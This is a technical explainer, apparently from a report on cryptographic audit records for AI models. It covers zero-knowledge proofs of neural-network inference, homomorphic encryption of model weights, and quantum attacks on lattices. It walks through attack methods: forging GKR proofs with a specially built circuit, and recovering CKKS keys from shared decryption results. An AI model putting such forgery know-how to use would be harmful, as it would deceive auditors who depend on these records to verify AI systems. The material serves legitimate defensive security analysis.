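Designers still cannot rely on these theorems to go back to 128 queries. Jeronimo bounds the chance of an unlucky ζ by n^c/q, where q is the size of the field and c is a constant that grows near capacity. If c were 10 and n were 2^20, the numerator would be 2^200, so for a 128-bit field the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. Some of this growth is unavoidable. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) shows that, for any whole number ℓ ≥ 2 and a suitable rate, there are tables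 over prime fields with about n^ℓ nearby polynomials at a constant distance from capacity.

*Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a more modest result that is closer to practical use. It stays within the Johnson bound and replaces the single random number ζ with α + βx, which varies along the table. For a table of 2^20 entries over a 128-bit field, the new bound on the mixing error is 2^-122, compared with the classical 2^-108. In a small test protocol, the change cut the prover's response from 80 to 68 KiB. Chiesa and colleagues caution that a full system's security also depends on the combined folding rounds, the queries, the commitments and Fiat–Shamir.

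This is a different kind of risk from the hardness assumptions in the rest of the record. A proximity gap is a statement about polynomials that is either true or false, and a developer who uses 256 queries doesn't need to rely on the unproved part of it.

### How Fiat–Shamir can fail

Fiat–Shamir is harder to avoid. Its most common failures are programming mistakes. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits described one it named Frozen Heart, in which software leaves some public values out of the hash. If the hash left out the claimed score, a developer could compute the checker's questions first and then look for a false score that satisfied them.

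*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack that works even on correctly implemented proofs based on GKR, a protocol that checks a circuit layer by layer, starting from its outputs. The prover commits only to the circuit's inputs.

Suppose a circuit has two outputs, and a cheat claims that both are 0. The checker draws a random number c and tests whether (1 − c) × first output + c × second output equals 0. Under Fiat–Shamir, c is instead a hash of the commitment to the inputs. The circuit receives those inputs, so the cheat can design it to compute the commitment, hash it to get c, and output c and c − 1. The weighted sum is then (1 − c)c + c(c − 1) = 0, so the test passes, and the cheat can complete the rest of the proof honestly.

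Changing the hash function does not help, because the cheat can design the circuit for the new one. Khovratovich and his co-authors also show that for any circuit and any desired output, they can construct a second circuit that computes the same function, but for which the verifier will accept a proof of that output even if it is incorrect. Testing the second circuit on sample inputs would not reveal the problem.

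This matters for AI because many provers for neural networks use GKR or its main ingredient, the sum-check protocol. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the networks' layered structure. zkLLM and zkLLMPoT are both built on sum-check. But the published attack needs a specially designed circuit, and an ordinary neural network does not compute a commitment to its own weights and hash it. The attack therefore does not directly apply to a prover that works on a fixed, published architecture.

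The danger comes from letting the developer supply the circuit. In the running example, the circuit already uses SHA-256 to check the commitment C, so a reviewer would expect hashing and could miss a small amount of extra hashing. The auditor should use its own software to generate the circuit from the published architecture, and the record should include that software.

This particular attack does not carry over to STARKs. A STARK prover commits to every intermediate value, so if the circuit hashed that commitment, the commitment would have to cover its own hash. This does not rule out other attacks.

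### Lattice-based SNARKs

A lattice-based SNARK replaces the Merkle tree with a commitment that allows addition. The prover writes its data as a list s of small numbers and publishes C = As modulo q, where A is a fixed public matrix. Anyone who could open C to two different lists s and s′ would have a short nonzero solution, s − s′, to the equation Ax = 0 modulo q. Finding such a solution is called the short integer solution problem, and no known algorithm, classical or quantum, solves it efficiently.

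In lattice-based proofs, the sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their contents. This keeps the proofs short, because the prover can merge many claims into one instead of revealing hundreds of Merkle paths. Adding makes the numbers larger, so the prover regularly splits them back into small digits.

According to a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*, Lattice Jolt's proofs are under 100 KB, while those of other quantum-resistant systems of its type are 200 to 600 KB or more. The comparison comes from the system's developers, who are part of an investment firm. Lattice Jolt did not yet have zero-knowledge when they announced it, so an auditor could not use that version to keep model weights secret. Practical lattice-based systems also use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry might help an attacker.

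Earlier lattice SNARKs needed stronger assumptions, which have held up poorly. Albrecht, Cini and colleagues (2022) based a SNARK on a new lattice knowledge assumption, meaning an assumption that anyone who produces a certain kind of object must know the secret behind it. Wee and Wu broke the assumption the following year using only ordinary computers.

In 2024, Debris-Alazard, Fallahpour and Stehlé showed that someone with a quantum computer can produce a set of noisy linear equations with a hidden solution, as in LWE, without knowing that solution. Several lattice-based SNARKs had assumed that nobody could do this. The result did not break LWE or produce a forged proof, but the designers could no longer explain why forgery should be impossible. That is damaging for a record that has to convince a court in 2040, even if nobody finds an attack. Newer designs avoid the assumption by relying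 on the short integer solution problem and Fiat–Shamir.

### What the proofs cost for neural networks

Proving time limits AI audits far more than proof size does. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead of SNARKs at 1,000 times the original computation or more. It cites zkLLM, which takes about 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. zkLLM's proofs are under 200 KB and take a few seconds to check. If one run covered each request and its answer, proving the 1,000 requests in the running example would take about ten days on one machine.

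zkLLM relies on discrete logarithms. A developer who wants quantum resistance could instead run the model inside a zkVM, meaning a simulated processor such as SP1 or Jolt. These systems have become much faster. CryptoSlate reports that the time to prove one Ethereum block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds. But a16z crypto puts Lattice Jolt's overhead at about 10,000 times. A 13-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens performs about 27 trillion multiplications, which take a single processor core about two and a half hours at three billion per second. At 10,000 times that, the proof would take nearly three years of one core's time.

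Specialised provers for neural networks perform far better, and they can also use hash-based commitments. Lagrange's DeepProve combines sum-check with a hash-based commitment and proved a full run of GPT-2 in 2025, though GPT-2 is about a hundred times smaller than zkLLM's largest model. Audit software has been slow to adopt hash-based proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues reviewed a STARK toolchain for ZKMLOps but measured only Halo2 and Groth16.

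Checking is fast in every family. The WHIR paper reports that checking a WHIR proof usually takes a few hundred microseconds.

Anchuri and colleagues propose another method that relies on hashes and takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The prover commits to all the network's internal values in a Merkle tree, and the checker follows a few random paths from output to input, recomputing each value. But the method reveals weights and internal values, and it is designed to detect a substantially different model, not every wrong step. It also suits a live check better than an archive. If the test caught cheating 99% of the time and the prover chose the paths by hashing, a dishonest prover could retry in private and expect to succeed after about 100 attempts.

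### The trap of wrapping a proof in Groth16

Many hash-based systems wrap the STARK in Groth16 and publish only the outer proof, as Google did with its attack circuits. On a blockchain, where users pay for every byte, replacing 300 KB with about 200 bytes saves a lot of money. Others need the wrapper to make their proofs zero-knowledge. *a16z Crypto Blog Analysis*, a third-party summary of the firm's posts, reports that most systems sold as "zkVMs" hide nothing without such a wrapper.

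As with Google's proof, a forger with a quantum computer only has to attack the wrapper, so using 256 queries inside it adds no protection against that forger. The audit record can be trusted only as long as the pairing assumption holds, even if the developer accurately describes its prover as a STARK.

An auditor can often identify a pairing-based wrapper from the file size. Hash-based proofs take up at least tens of kilobytes, so a proof of a few hundred bytes is almost certainly pairing-based. The auditor can confirm this from the checking program's verification key, because a Groth16 key consists of points on an elliptic curve.

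Saving space matters little for an audit record. Even a very cautious hash-based proof, with 512 queries and 384-bit hashes, would be about 1.8 MB by the estimate above, smaller than many photographs. The developer should store a STARK that is itself zero-knowledge in the record. If a regulator also wants a short proof for a public register, the developer can publish a wrapped copy, as long as the archive keeps the original.

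## What keeps homomorphically encrypted weights secret?

Homomorphically encrypted weights stay secret only if Ring-LWE, a structured version of the problem of solving noisy linear equations, is hard to solve. At the parameters in common use, the best known attack would take about 2^128 steps. But schemes that can run neural networks also require publishing material derived from the secret key. In the most popular scheme, an auditor who sees an unprotected result can compute the key without solving Ring-LWE.

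### Learning with errors

Suppose the secret is the pair s = (5, 9) and all arithmetic is modulo 101. Two equations with random coefficients are

23s₁ + 58s₂ = 31 and 71s₁ + 14s₂ = 77.

School algebra recovers the secret at once. But if we add an error of 1 to the first right-hand side and −1 to the second, they become 32 and 76, and the same algebra gives (50, 26), which is useless for finding the secret. Eliminating an unknown multiplies the errors by large numbers, and taking remainders modulo 101 then scatters them over the whole range from 0 to 100.

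An attacker can solve for two unknowns by trying all 10,201 pairs and, given a few more equations, keeping the pair that leaves only small errors. No known method can feasibly solve for thousands of unknowns.

*Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues) defines two forms of the learning with errors (LWE) problem. In both, the attacker receives pairs (a, b), where a is a random list of n numbers and b = a·s + e modulo q, for a secret s and a small random error e. In search LWE, the attacker must find s, while in decision LWE they must only tell whether the pairs were made this way or picked completely at random. Encryption relies on the decision form, because numbers that look random can mask a message.

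Plain LWE is bulky, since n equations in n unknowns need n² coefficients. Ring-LWE replaces each list with a polynomial that has N coefficients and uses the rule X^N = −1. For N = 2, let a = 23 + 58X and s = 1 − X. Their product is

as = 23 + 35X − 58X² = 81 + 35X,

because X² = −1. This one product stands for two equations, 23s₀ − 58s₁ = 81 and 58s₀ + 23s₁ = 35, which share the same two coefficients. At N = 65,536, the saving is from 4.3 billion coefficients to 65,536. Bossuat and colleagues treat Ring-LWE as if it were plain LWE when they estimate security, since they know of no attack that exploits the structure.

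### How CKKS encrypts a vector of weights

CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, is the usual scheme for neural networks because it handles real numbers. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) used it to run a language model.

1. **Encode.** Turn a vector of up to N/2 weights into a polynomial, multiply it by a large scaling factor Δ and round the coefficients to whole numbers. Call the result m.
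2. **Encrypt.** Pick a random polynomial a and a small error e, and output the pair (a, b) with b = −as + m + e modulo Q.
3. **Decrypt.** Compute as + b, which equals m + e.

Continuing the toy example, let m = 40 + 10X and e = 1 − X. Then b = 61 + 75X modulo 101, and decryption gives 41 + 9X, which still includes the error. CKKS never removes the error, but Δ is so large that it only affects the last few digits. According to OpenMined's *CKKS explained, Part 3*, encrypting 2 and 3 and adding them might give 4.99 or 5.01.

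To add two ciphertexts, the third party adds their parts. Multiplying them is harder, because

(b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s) = b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²,

and the last term contains s². The developer therefore publishes an evaluation key, which is essentially an encryption of s² under s. With it, the third party can convert the product back into an ordinary two-part ciphertext, a step called relinearisation. Other evaluation keys let it rotate the vector inside a ciphertext, which it needs for adding up the terms of a matrix product.

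### Why the modulus and the ring are so large

If the scale Δ is 1,000, a weight of 0.25 becomes 250, and an error of 1 makes it 251. An input of 0.4 becomes 400, and an error of −2 makes it 398. Their product is 99,898, which represents 0.099898 at a scale of one million. To return to the original scale, the third party divides by 1,000 and rounds, which gives 100, representing 0.1. This rescaling also divides the modulus by 1,000.

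Each successive multiplication therefore uses up part of the modulus. In one example parameter set from Bossuat and colleagues, a ciphertext starts with a modulus Q of 1,511 bits, which is 60 bits for the final result plus 25 levels of 58 bits each. Once the levels are used up, the third party must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which in effect runs the decryption procedure under encryption. Bootstrapping uses 19 of the 25 levels and leaves six for useful work.

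A large modulus makes Ring-LWE easier to solve. The errors are only about 3 in size, so with a modulus of 1,511 bits the equations are almost exact, and the designer has to compensate with more unknowns. ML-KEM, the key-exchange standard, never multiplies two ciphertexts, so it needs only a 12-bit modulus and polynomials of 256 coefficients, used in groups of two to four. Homomorphic encryption that supports bootstrapping typically uses polynomials of between 2^15 and 2^17 coefficients.

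Bossuat and colleagues calculated the largest modulus that still gives 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, for secrets with coefficients chosen evenly from −1, 0 and 1:

| Ring dimension N | Largest modulus, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 26 |
| 8,192 | 214 |
| 32,768 | 868 |
| 65,536 | 1,747 |
| 131,072 | 3,523 |

### Estimating the security

These limits come from estimates of how much computation lattice reduction takes. An attacker can turn the noisy equations into a lattice in which an unusually short vector contains the secret and the errors. The standard algorithm, BKZ, starts with long vectors and shortens them by working on blocks of β dimensions at a time. Larger blocks give shorter vectors, but the best classical method needs about 2^(0.292β) steps per block, so adding 24 dimensions to the block makes the attack roughly 128 times slower.

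A standard measure of how well BKZ has done is a number δ slightly above 1, where smaller is better. As a rule of thumb, the attack needs

log₂ δ ≤ (log₂ q)/(4N).

The difficulty depends mostly on the ratio of log₂ q to N, which is why doubling N in the table allows about twice as many bits in the modulus.

The example set has these parameters:

- ring dimension N = 65,536, which gives 32,768 slots for weights;
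- a total modulus PQ of 1,691 bits, of which the extra 180-bit factor P appears only in the evaluation keys;
- errors with a standard deviation of 3.19, and a secret with coefficients chosen evenly from −1, 0 and 1.

The rule gives δ ≈ 1.0045, which corresponds to a block size of about 335. Each block would take roughly 2^98 steps, and the overhead of processing many blocks in such a large lattice brings the total to at least 2^128 steps.

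Bossuat and colleagues give no figure for quantum attackers. They removed their quantum tables after feedback on a draft, because the gain from quantum computers looked small even under very optimistic assumptions about quantum memory. The fastest known quantum method lowers the 0.292 in the exponent to about 0.257, which at a block size of 335 saves the attacker 12 bits and leaves about 116. This rough estimate assumes the attacker has a huge quantum-readable memory and ignores the resources needed to build and run it.

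Designers get such numbers from the Lattice Estimator, an open-source program that calculates how much computation many known attacks would take and reports the lowest figure. Its output depends on disputed assumptions. Bossuat and colleagues note that researchers have criticised one of its built-in attack analyses, and that the program leaves out several attacks on secrets with few nonzero entries.

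The estimates have been fairly stable, though. The homomorphic encryption community adopted its first tables in 2018, and many libraries have used them since, according to its *Security Guidelines* page. Those tables allowed a modulus of 881 bits at N = 32,768, while the 2024 version allows 868, a difference of about two bits of security. Software sometimes exceeds the limits. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) aims for 128 bits of security but allows a modulus of up to 1,782 bits at N = 65,536. By the rule above, this gives about three bits less security than the 1,747-bit limit.

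A developer worried about the next few decades can choose a much larger security margin. At N = 131,072, the 2024 tables allow a modulus of up to 1,866 bits for 256-bit security, which is enough for the example's full 1,691 bits. Each ciphertext doubles in size but holds twice as many weights, so the encrypted model stays the same size. Each operation takes a little more than twice as long but processes twice as many numbers. The larger margin protects well against gradual improvements in lattice reduction, but not against a fundamentally better algorithm.

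### Secrets with few nonzero entries

Many implementations use a sparse secret, in which only a few dozen of the 65,536 coefficients are nonzero, because it makes bootstrapping faster. There are about 2^426 such secrets with 32 nonzero entries, too many to try. But an attacker could pick half of the coefficients and guess that they are all zero. The guess is right about once in 2^32 attempts, and each attempt involves solving a problem with half the dimension and the same modulus. A 1,747-bit modulus is twice the table's limit for that smaller dimension.

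Cerium avoids this by using a dense secret for most of the computation and switching to one with 32 nonzero entries only during bootstrapping. This technique depends on keeping the modulus small while the sparse secret is in use. The small modulus makes lattice reduction much harder, so the main danger is meet-in-the-middle attacks, which split the secret into parts and look for matching pieces.

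Designers disagree about how much computation such attacks would take. *TUTTI* (2026) argues that widely used formulas for the leading attack, Meet-LWE, underestimate the work by at least 25 bits for sparse secrets. On that basis, it bootstraps a single number with a ring dimension of N = 2^13, where an earlier estimate required 2^15. Its estimates do not cover attacks that combine Meet-LWE with lattice reduction, which have reduced the work by up to 18 bits on other parameter sets. *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026) still finds that an older hybrid attack is the best against its own sparse secrets. In that design, increasing the secret's nonzero entries from 64 to 128 would add only about 7% to the homomorphic operations in bootstrapping. For weights that must stay secret for ten years or more, using more nonzero entries seems a better choice than using a smaller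 ring.

Another line of attack uses machine learning. SALSA, published in 2022, trains a transformer to predict b from a and then uses the trained model to work out the secret. Sparse secrets are easier to attack this way because only a few terms are added together, so the sum wraps around the modulus less often. *SALSA VERDE* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to 512 dimensions and to secrets with entries of −1, 0 and 1.

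A later attack, Cool and Cruel, uses statistics instead of a transformer. As *NoMod* (2025) explains, lattice reduction shrinks most columns of the equations but leaves some almost completely random. The attacker guesses the secret's entries in those "cruel" columns by brute force. An improved version recovers the remaining entries by linear regression. *TAPAS* (2025) tested both attacks only on secrets that were already known to be recoverable and had just three or four cruel bits.

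These experiments are far from the example set, which has 65,536 dimensions and roughly 44,000 nonzero entries. Bossuat and colleagues excluded machine-learning attacks from their estimates because it was unclear whether they could compete at the sizes used in homomorphic encryption. But the experiments in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) recovered much denser secrets when the software used a poor random number generator.

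### The published evaluation keys

An evaluation key encrypts a function of the secret key s, such as s², under s itself. The Ring-LWE assumption doesn't cover messages that depend on the secret key, so designers also have to assume circular security, meaning that publishing such ciphertexts is safe.

Ordinary encryption security does not guarantee circular security, which means that a scheme stays secure when it encrypts its own secret key. For example, any secure scheme could be modified to output the message unencrypted whenever the message is the secret key. The modified scheme would remain secure for every other message, and an attacker who doesn't know the key could not request an encryption of it. But the scheme would fail completely as soon as the owner encrypted the key. CKKS does not do this, and nobody has published an attack on its circular security, but there is no proof of that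 security from Ring-LWE alone.

An attacker can also store the evaluation keys. Jayashankar and colleagues put the total size of these keys at 10 to 50 GB for machine learning. The keys use the larger modulus PQ, which makes them slightly easier to attack than the encrypted weights, so the security estimate has to use PQ. A thief with only these keys could start looking for the secret key s immediately.

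### How a shared result can reveal the key

Li and Micciancio's *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* describes a much faster way to find the key. In the toy example, an auditor holds the ciphertext, in which b = 61 + 75X, and the developer shares the decrypted result, 41 + 9X. The auditor subtracts b and gets 81 + 35X, which equals a·s. The auditor knows a, so this gives two equations with no noise, which school algebra solves to get s = 1 − X.

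If the developer had shared the true message, 40 + 10X, the subtraction would have given 80 + 36X. That differs from a·s by the error, so the auditor would again have to solve a noisy problem. The leak comes entirely from the error left in the result the developer shared.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on four major open-source libraries, using computations such as means and variances. It recovered the whole key very quickly and with high probability. The attacker only has to look at results, without tampering with anything.

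In the second variant of the running example, the third party holds the encrypted weights and the developer decrypts the output. If the developer returns the raw decrypted vector, the third party can decrypt the entire model the same day. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a similar case, in which several companies pool encrypted data to train a model, and one of them uses the decrypted model to recover the key and read the others' data. *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) responded by examining which applications the attack affects and how the libraries had changed.

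The standard fix is noise flooding, in which the developer adds random noise much larger than the error before sharing a result. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024) cite a 2022 proof that enough noise makes CKKS secure in this setting. In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, Nabokov (2024) recovered keys from versions that based the amount of noise on the average error instead of the worst case. An audit can often avoid most of the problem by releasing less information. For example, rounding a computed count of 973.0004 to 973 before release reveals almost nothing about the error, as long as the error is far too small to change the rounding.

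Exact schemes are not automatically immune. Bossuat and colleagues describe related attacks on them that exploit occasional decryption failures.

### The size of an encrypted model

In the example set, a fresh ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients of 1,511 bits each, or 24.8 MB. It holds 32,768 weights. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 213,600 ciphertexts, and the total is

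213,600 × 24.8 MB ≈ 5.3 TB.

The same weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits each, so encryption makes the model about 380 times larger.

The developer can halve the size by sending a short seed from which the third party regenerates every random polynomial a. Starting with a 118-bit modulus, enough for a single multiplication, reduces the size further to about 210 GB, but the third party must then bootstrap the weights before using them in a longer chain of multiplications.

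Arranging the weights for efficient matrix multiplication can instead increase their size, because it often requires many copies of the same weights. Jayashankar and colleagues found that the encoded but unencrypted weights of Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, would take up 112 TB in such a layout. They compressed this to 982 GB by storing each repeated value once. Encryption would hide the repetition, so this method would not work on encrypted weights.

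All 213,600 ciphertexts use the same secret s, since the third party can only add or multiply ciphertexts that share a key. A single ciphertext gives an attacker 65,536 noisy equations in 65,536 unknowns, enough to make breaking the whole model no harder than breaking one ciphertext. Once the attacker has s, decrypting each ciphertext takes one polynomial multiplication. Scaling up the timings in *nGraph-HE2* (2019) suggests about 12 milliseconds per ciphertext, or 45 minutes in total on one processor core, which is less time than it takes to read 5.3 TB from a hard drive.

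Giving each layer its own key would not solve this. To pass results from one layer to the next, the third party would need key-switching keys, each of which encrypts one layer's secret key under the next layer's. Someone who broke the last key in the chain could decrypt all the earlier ones.

### How large a model can run under encryption?

Researchers can now run language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on encrypted prompts. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so on a single graphics processor in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically divides the work among several graphics processors. The table shows the time taken to process the prompt and produce the first token of the answer.

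| System | Model | Prompt | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 encrypted tokens | 1 H100 | 366 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 4,096 tokens, the last 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 encrypted tokens | 8 B200s | 43 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 encrypted tokens and 2 public ones | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |

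A later version of Park's system takes 20 seconds, according to a figure cited by You and colleagues. Jayashankar and colleagues report that one B200 does the same job in 0.02 seconds without encryption. Their encrypted run takes about 2,000 times as long on eight processors and includes 5,890 bootstraps.

Later tokens are slow too, at 33 seconds each in Park's original system. At that speed, a 20-token answer takes about 12 minutes, and the 1,000 requests in the running example would take eight graphics processors more than eight days.

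An audit of secret weights would take longer still, because all four systems encrypt the user's prompt and leave the weights readable. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude the weights from what they protect. In the running example, the test is public and the weights are secret, so the first layer multiplies encrypted weights by public data. Its output depends on the weights and must stay encrypted, so every later layer has to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted data.

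In the nGraph-HE2 timings at N = 2^14, multiplying a ciphertext by public data takes 0.9 milliseconds. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes 3.5 milliseconds and relinearising the product takes another 27.7, about 33 times as long in total. A matrix multiplication can add up many products before relinearising once, so the slowdown for those layers is probably between 4 and 33 times. *FAME* (2025) presents specialised hardware for multiplying two encrypted matrices, including one from a third-party model provider, but it accelerates only matrix multiplication, not a complete language model.

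## Is the algebraic structure of the lattices a weak point?

The algebraic structure is a weak point in theory. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits it, and the algorithm's running time grows far more slowly with ring size than that of earlier attacks. At real key sizes it would still take an impractical amount of computation, even on a large quantum computer. But homomorphic encryption relies on this structure more than ordinary encryption does, and its usual defence, a larger ring, would add little protection against an improved version of the algorithm.

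### What the structure saves and what it may give away

Algebraic structure speeds up the arithmetic as well as shrinking the keys. Multiplying a secret by an unstructured matrix with 65,536 rows and columns takes 4.3 billion multiplications. Ring-LWE can do the equivalent job in about 1.6 million by using a version of the fast Fourier transform.

Key exchange gains much less from algebraic structure. FrodoKEM, which is based on plain LWE, has a 9,616-byte public key at its lowest security level, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking why the standards did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

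ML-KEM lies between the two extremes. It uses Module-LWE, in which the public matrix is a k-by-k grid of polynomials with n coefficients each, and k is called the rank. ML-KEM reaches higher security levels by raising k from 2 to 4 and keeping n at 256. Ring-LWE is the case k = 1, with one very large polynomial.

The structure gives an attacker a symmetry to exploit. In the toy ring where X² = −1 and coefficients are taken modulo 101, suppose a = 23 + 58X, the secret s = 1 − X and the error e = 1 − X, so that b = as + e = 82 + 34X. Multiplying a and b by X gives 43 + 23X and 67 + 82X, which form another valid noisy equation for the same secret, with an equally small error of 1 + X. In a ring of dimension 65,536, repeated multiplication by X turns each equation into 65,535 others like this.

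Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the copies contain no new information and that the most practical attacks ignore them. The danger is an algorithm that uses the symmetry itself, as Shor's algorithm uses a repeating pattern.

### The first ideal-lattice schemes

Quantum algorithms have already broken schemes with even more structure. In 2010 Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren proposed an early homomorphic encryption scheme whose secret key was a ring element g with small coefficients. The public key described the ideal of g, the set of all its multiples. The British intelligence agency GCHQ designed a similar scheme, Soliloquy, and abandoned it after finding a quantum attack.

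The attack has two steps. A quantum computer first finds some generator h, meaning an element with the same set of multiples as g. This step builds on *A quantum algorithm for computing the unit group*, by Eisenträger, Hallgren and colleagues. Any two generators differ by a unit factor, where a unit is a ring element whose inverse is also in the ring. So h is g times an unknown unit, and it usually has enormous coefficients.

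In the second step, an ordinary computer can remove the unit. For example, in the ring of numbers a + b√2 with whole a and b, u = 1 + √2 is a unit. Suppose the secret is g = 5 + √2 and the quantum computer returns h = 45 + 32√2. Changing the sign of √2 turns h, which is about 90.255, into about −0.255. Ignoring signs, the ratio is about 354. Each factor of u multiplies this ratio by about 5.83, and 354 is about 5.83 to the power 3.33, so the attacker rounds to 3 and divides h by u³ = 7 + 5√2, which gives the secret, 5 + √2.

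The rings used in cryptography have many independent units, but mathematicians know a set of them for which this rounding works well. Cramer, Ducas, Peikert and Regev proved that it works in 2016, which completed the attack.

Ring-LWE survived because its attacker has to find a short pair of ring elements, the secret and the error. The candidate pairs form a module lattice of rank two, which has no single generator to look for. In *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)*, Luo claimed in May 2026 to overcome this obstacle and solve Module-LWE in polynomial time on a quantum computer. Critics who read all four parts found errors and contradictions in them, including a badly defined procedure at the centre of the quantum attack, and did not accept the conclusions.

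### Chen's error and the dihedral coset problem

Other researchers have looked for quantum attacks that don't rely on algebraic structure. In April 2024, Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for plain LWE in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*. It would have worked when the ratio of the modulus to the error was large enough, and a fixed power of n could be enough. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step, which Chen did not know how to fix.

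The condition on the modulus would have exposed homomorphic encryption before ML-KEM. ML-KEM has a modulus of 3,329 and errors of at most 3, so the ratio of modulus to error is about a thousand. The CKKS example set has errors of a similar size but a modulus of 1,691 bits. An attacker can scale a CKKS ciphertext down to a smaller modulus, so a method that needs a ratio between these two would still work on CKKS.

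Another line of work uses the dihedral coset problem. The attacker receives many quantum states, each a superposition of the pairs (0, x) and (1, x + s) with a fresh random x, and must find s. In Shor's algorithm, a measurement leaves many regularly spaced points, and the Fourier transform finds the spacing. In the dihedral coset problem, only two points remain, and the transform returns a random label y and a qubit whose phase is shifted by ys/M of a full circle, where M is the modulus.

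If y were M/2, the qubit would make half a turn for an odd s and none for an even s, so one measurement would reveal the last bit of s. This label almost never appears by chance, so a quantum sieve produces it by combining pairs of qubits and discarding most of the results.

Oded Regev showed in 2002 that an efficient solution to the dihedral coset problem would break lattice problems, but the translation produces a hidden number s with about n² bits and supplies only polynomially many quantum states. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best general sieve is no improvement on ordinary computers for these inputs. The sieve takes about 2^(n²/log n) steps, while lattice reduction on an ordinary computer takes about 2^n, ignoring constants in both exponents.

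Bai and colleagues found a much faster sieve for a version in which the modulus is a power of two and each state contains a longer run of points, x, x + s, x + 2s and so on. But the sieve uses more states than an LWE problem can provide. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) extended the method to powers of other primes, but the extended method also needs too many states.

Neither of the two 2026 developments that seemed to bring this approach closer to real encryption provides a working attack. Wen and Zheng proved in a CRYPTO paper that Module-LWE is equivalent to a related coset problem, but they list adapting the known sieves to that problem as an open question. Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for the dihedral coset problem itself. By 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had proved that his algorithm cannot work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm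 for Lattice Problems* (2026). The algorithm uses only the leading bits of sums computed from the labels y, and it does not use the labels at all after its third step. The fault is in the algorithm rather than in Simon's analysis, so a better proof could not fix it.

### Anthropic's quasi-polynomial algorithm

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had earlier reported an attack on the lattice-based signature scheme HAWK. On 30 November, the company released a collection of papers on lattices. The main paper gives an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for module lattices of small rank. Three independent researchers confirmed this theoretical attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

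The paper's title became known before the paper was released. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the title so he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess titles until one matched the hash. Hoskinson had hashed the title without a secret random string, so a correct guess was easy to confirm.

The most detailed assessment comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, some of whose members had received the results on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the algorithm as solving certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. It works over power-of-two cyclotomic rings, in which Xⁿ = −1 and n is a power of two. CKKS and ML-KEM both use such rings. Ignoring polynomial factors in the length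 of the input, the running time is

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n), which is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

If poly(k) and all the hidden constants were 1, the attack would take n^(log₂ n) steps, which equals 2^((log₂ n)²). That is 2^64 for n = 256, 2^81 for n = 512 and 2^100 for n = 1,024. With the modulus and error fixed, the exponent of a lattice-reduction attack roughly doubles each time n doubles.

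The real constants are much larger than 1. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two main lattice standards. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. Since (log₂ 256)² is only 64, the rank and the constants together must multiply the exponent by more than 15. For comparison, Google's circuit for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve needs about 2^26 Toffoli gates. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the new attack's runtimes as longer than the life of the galaxy.

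The rank explains part of the difference between this estimate and the first reactions. Before the release, Aaronson wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. He wrote that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this dependence on the rank.

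Ryan notes that the modulus, the error and the rank also have an outsized effect on whether an attack succeeds, and that the speed-up appears only at ring degrees far above the 256, 512 and 1,024 that the NIST schemes use.

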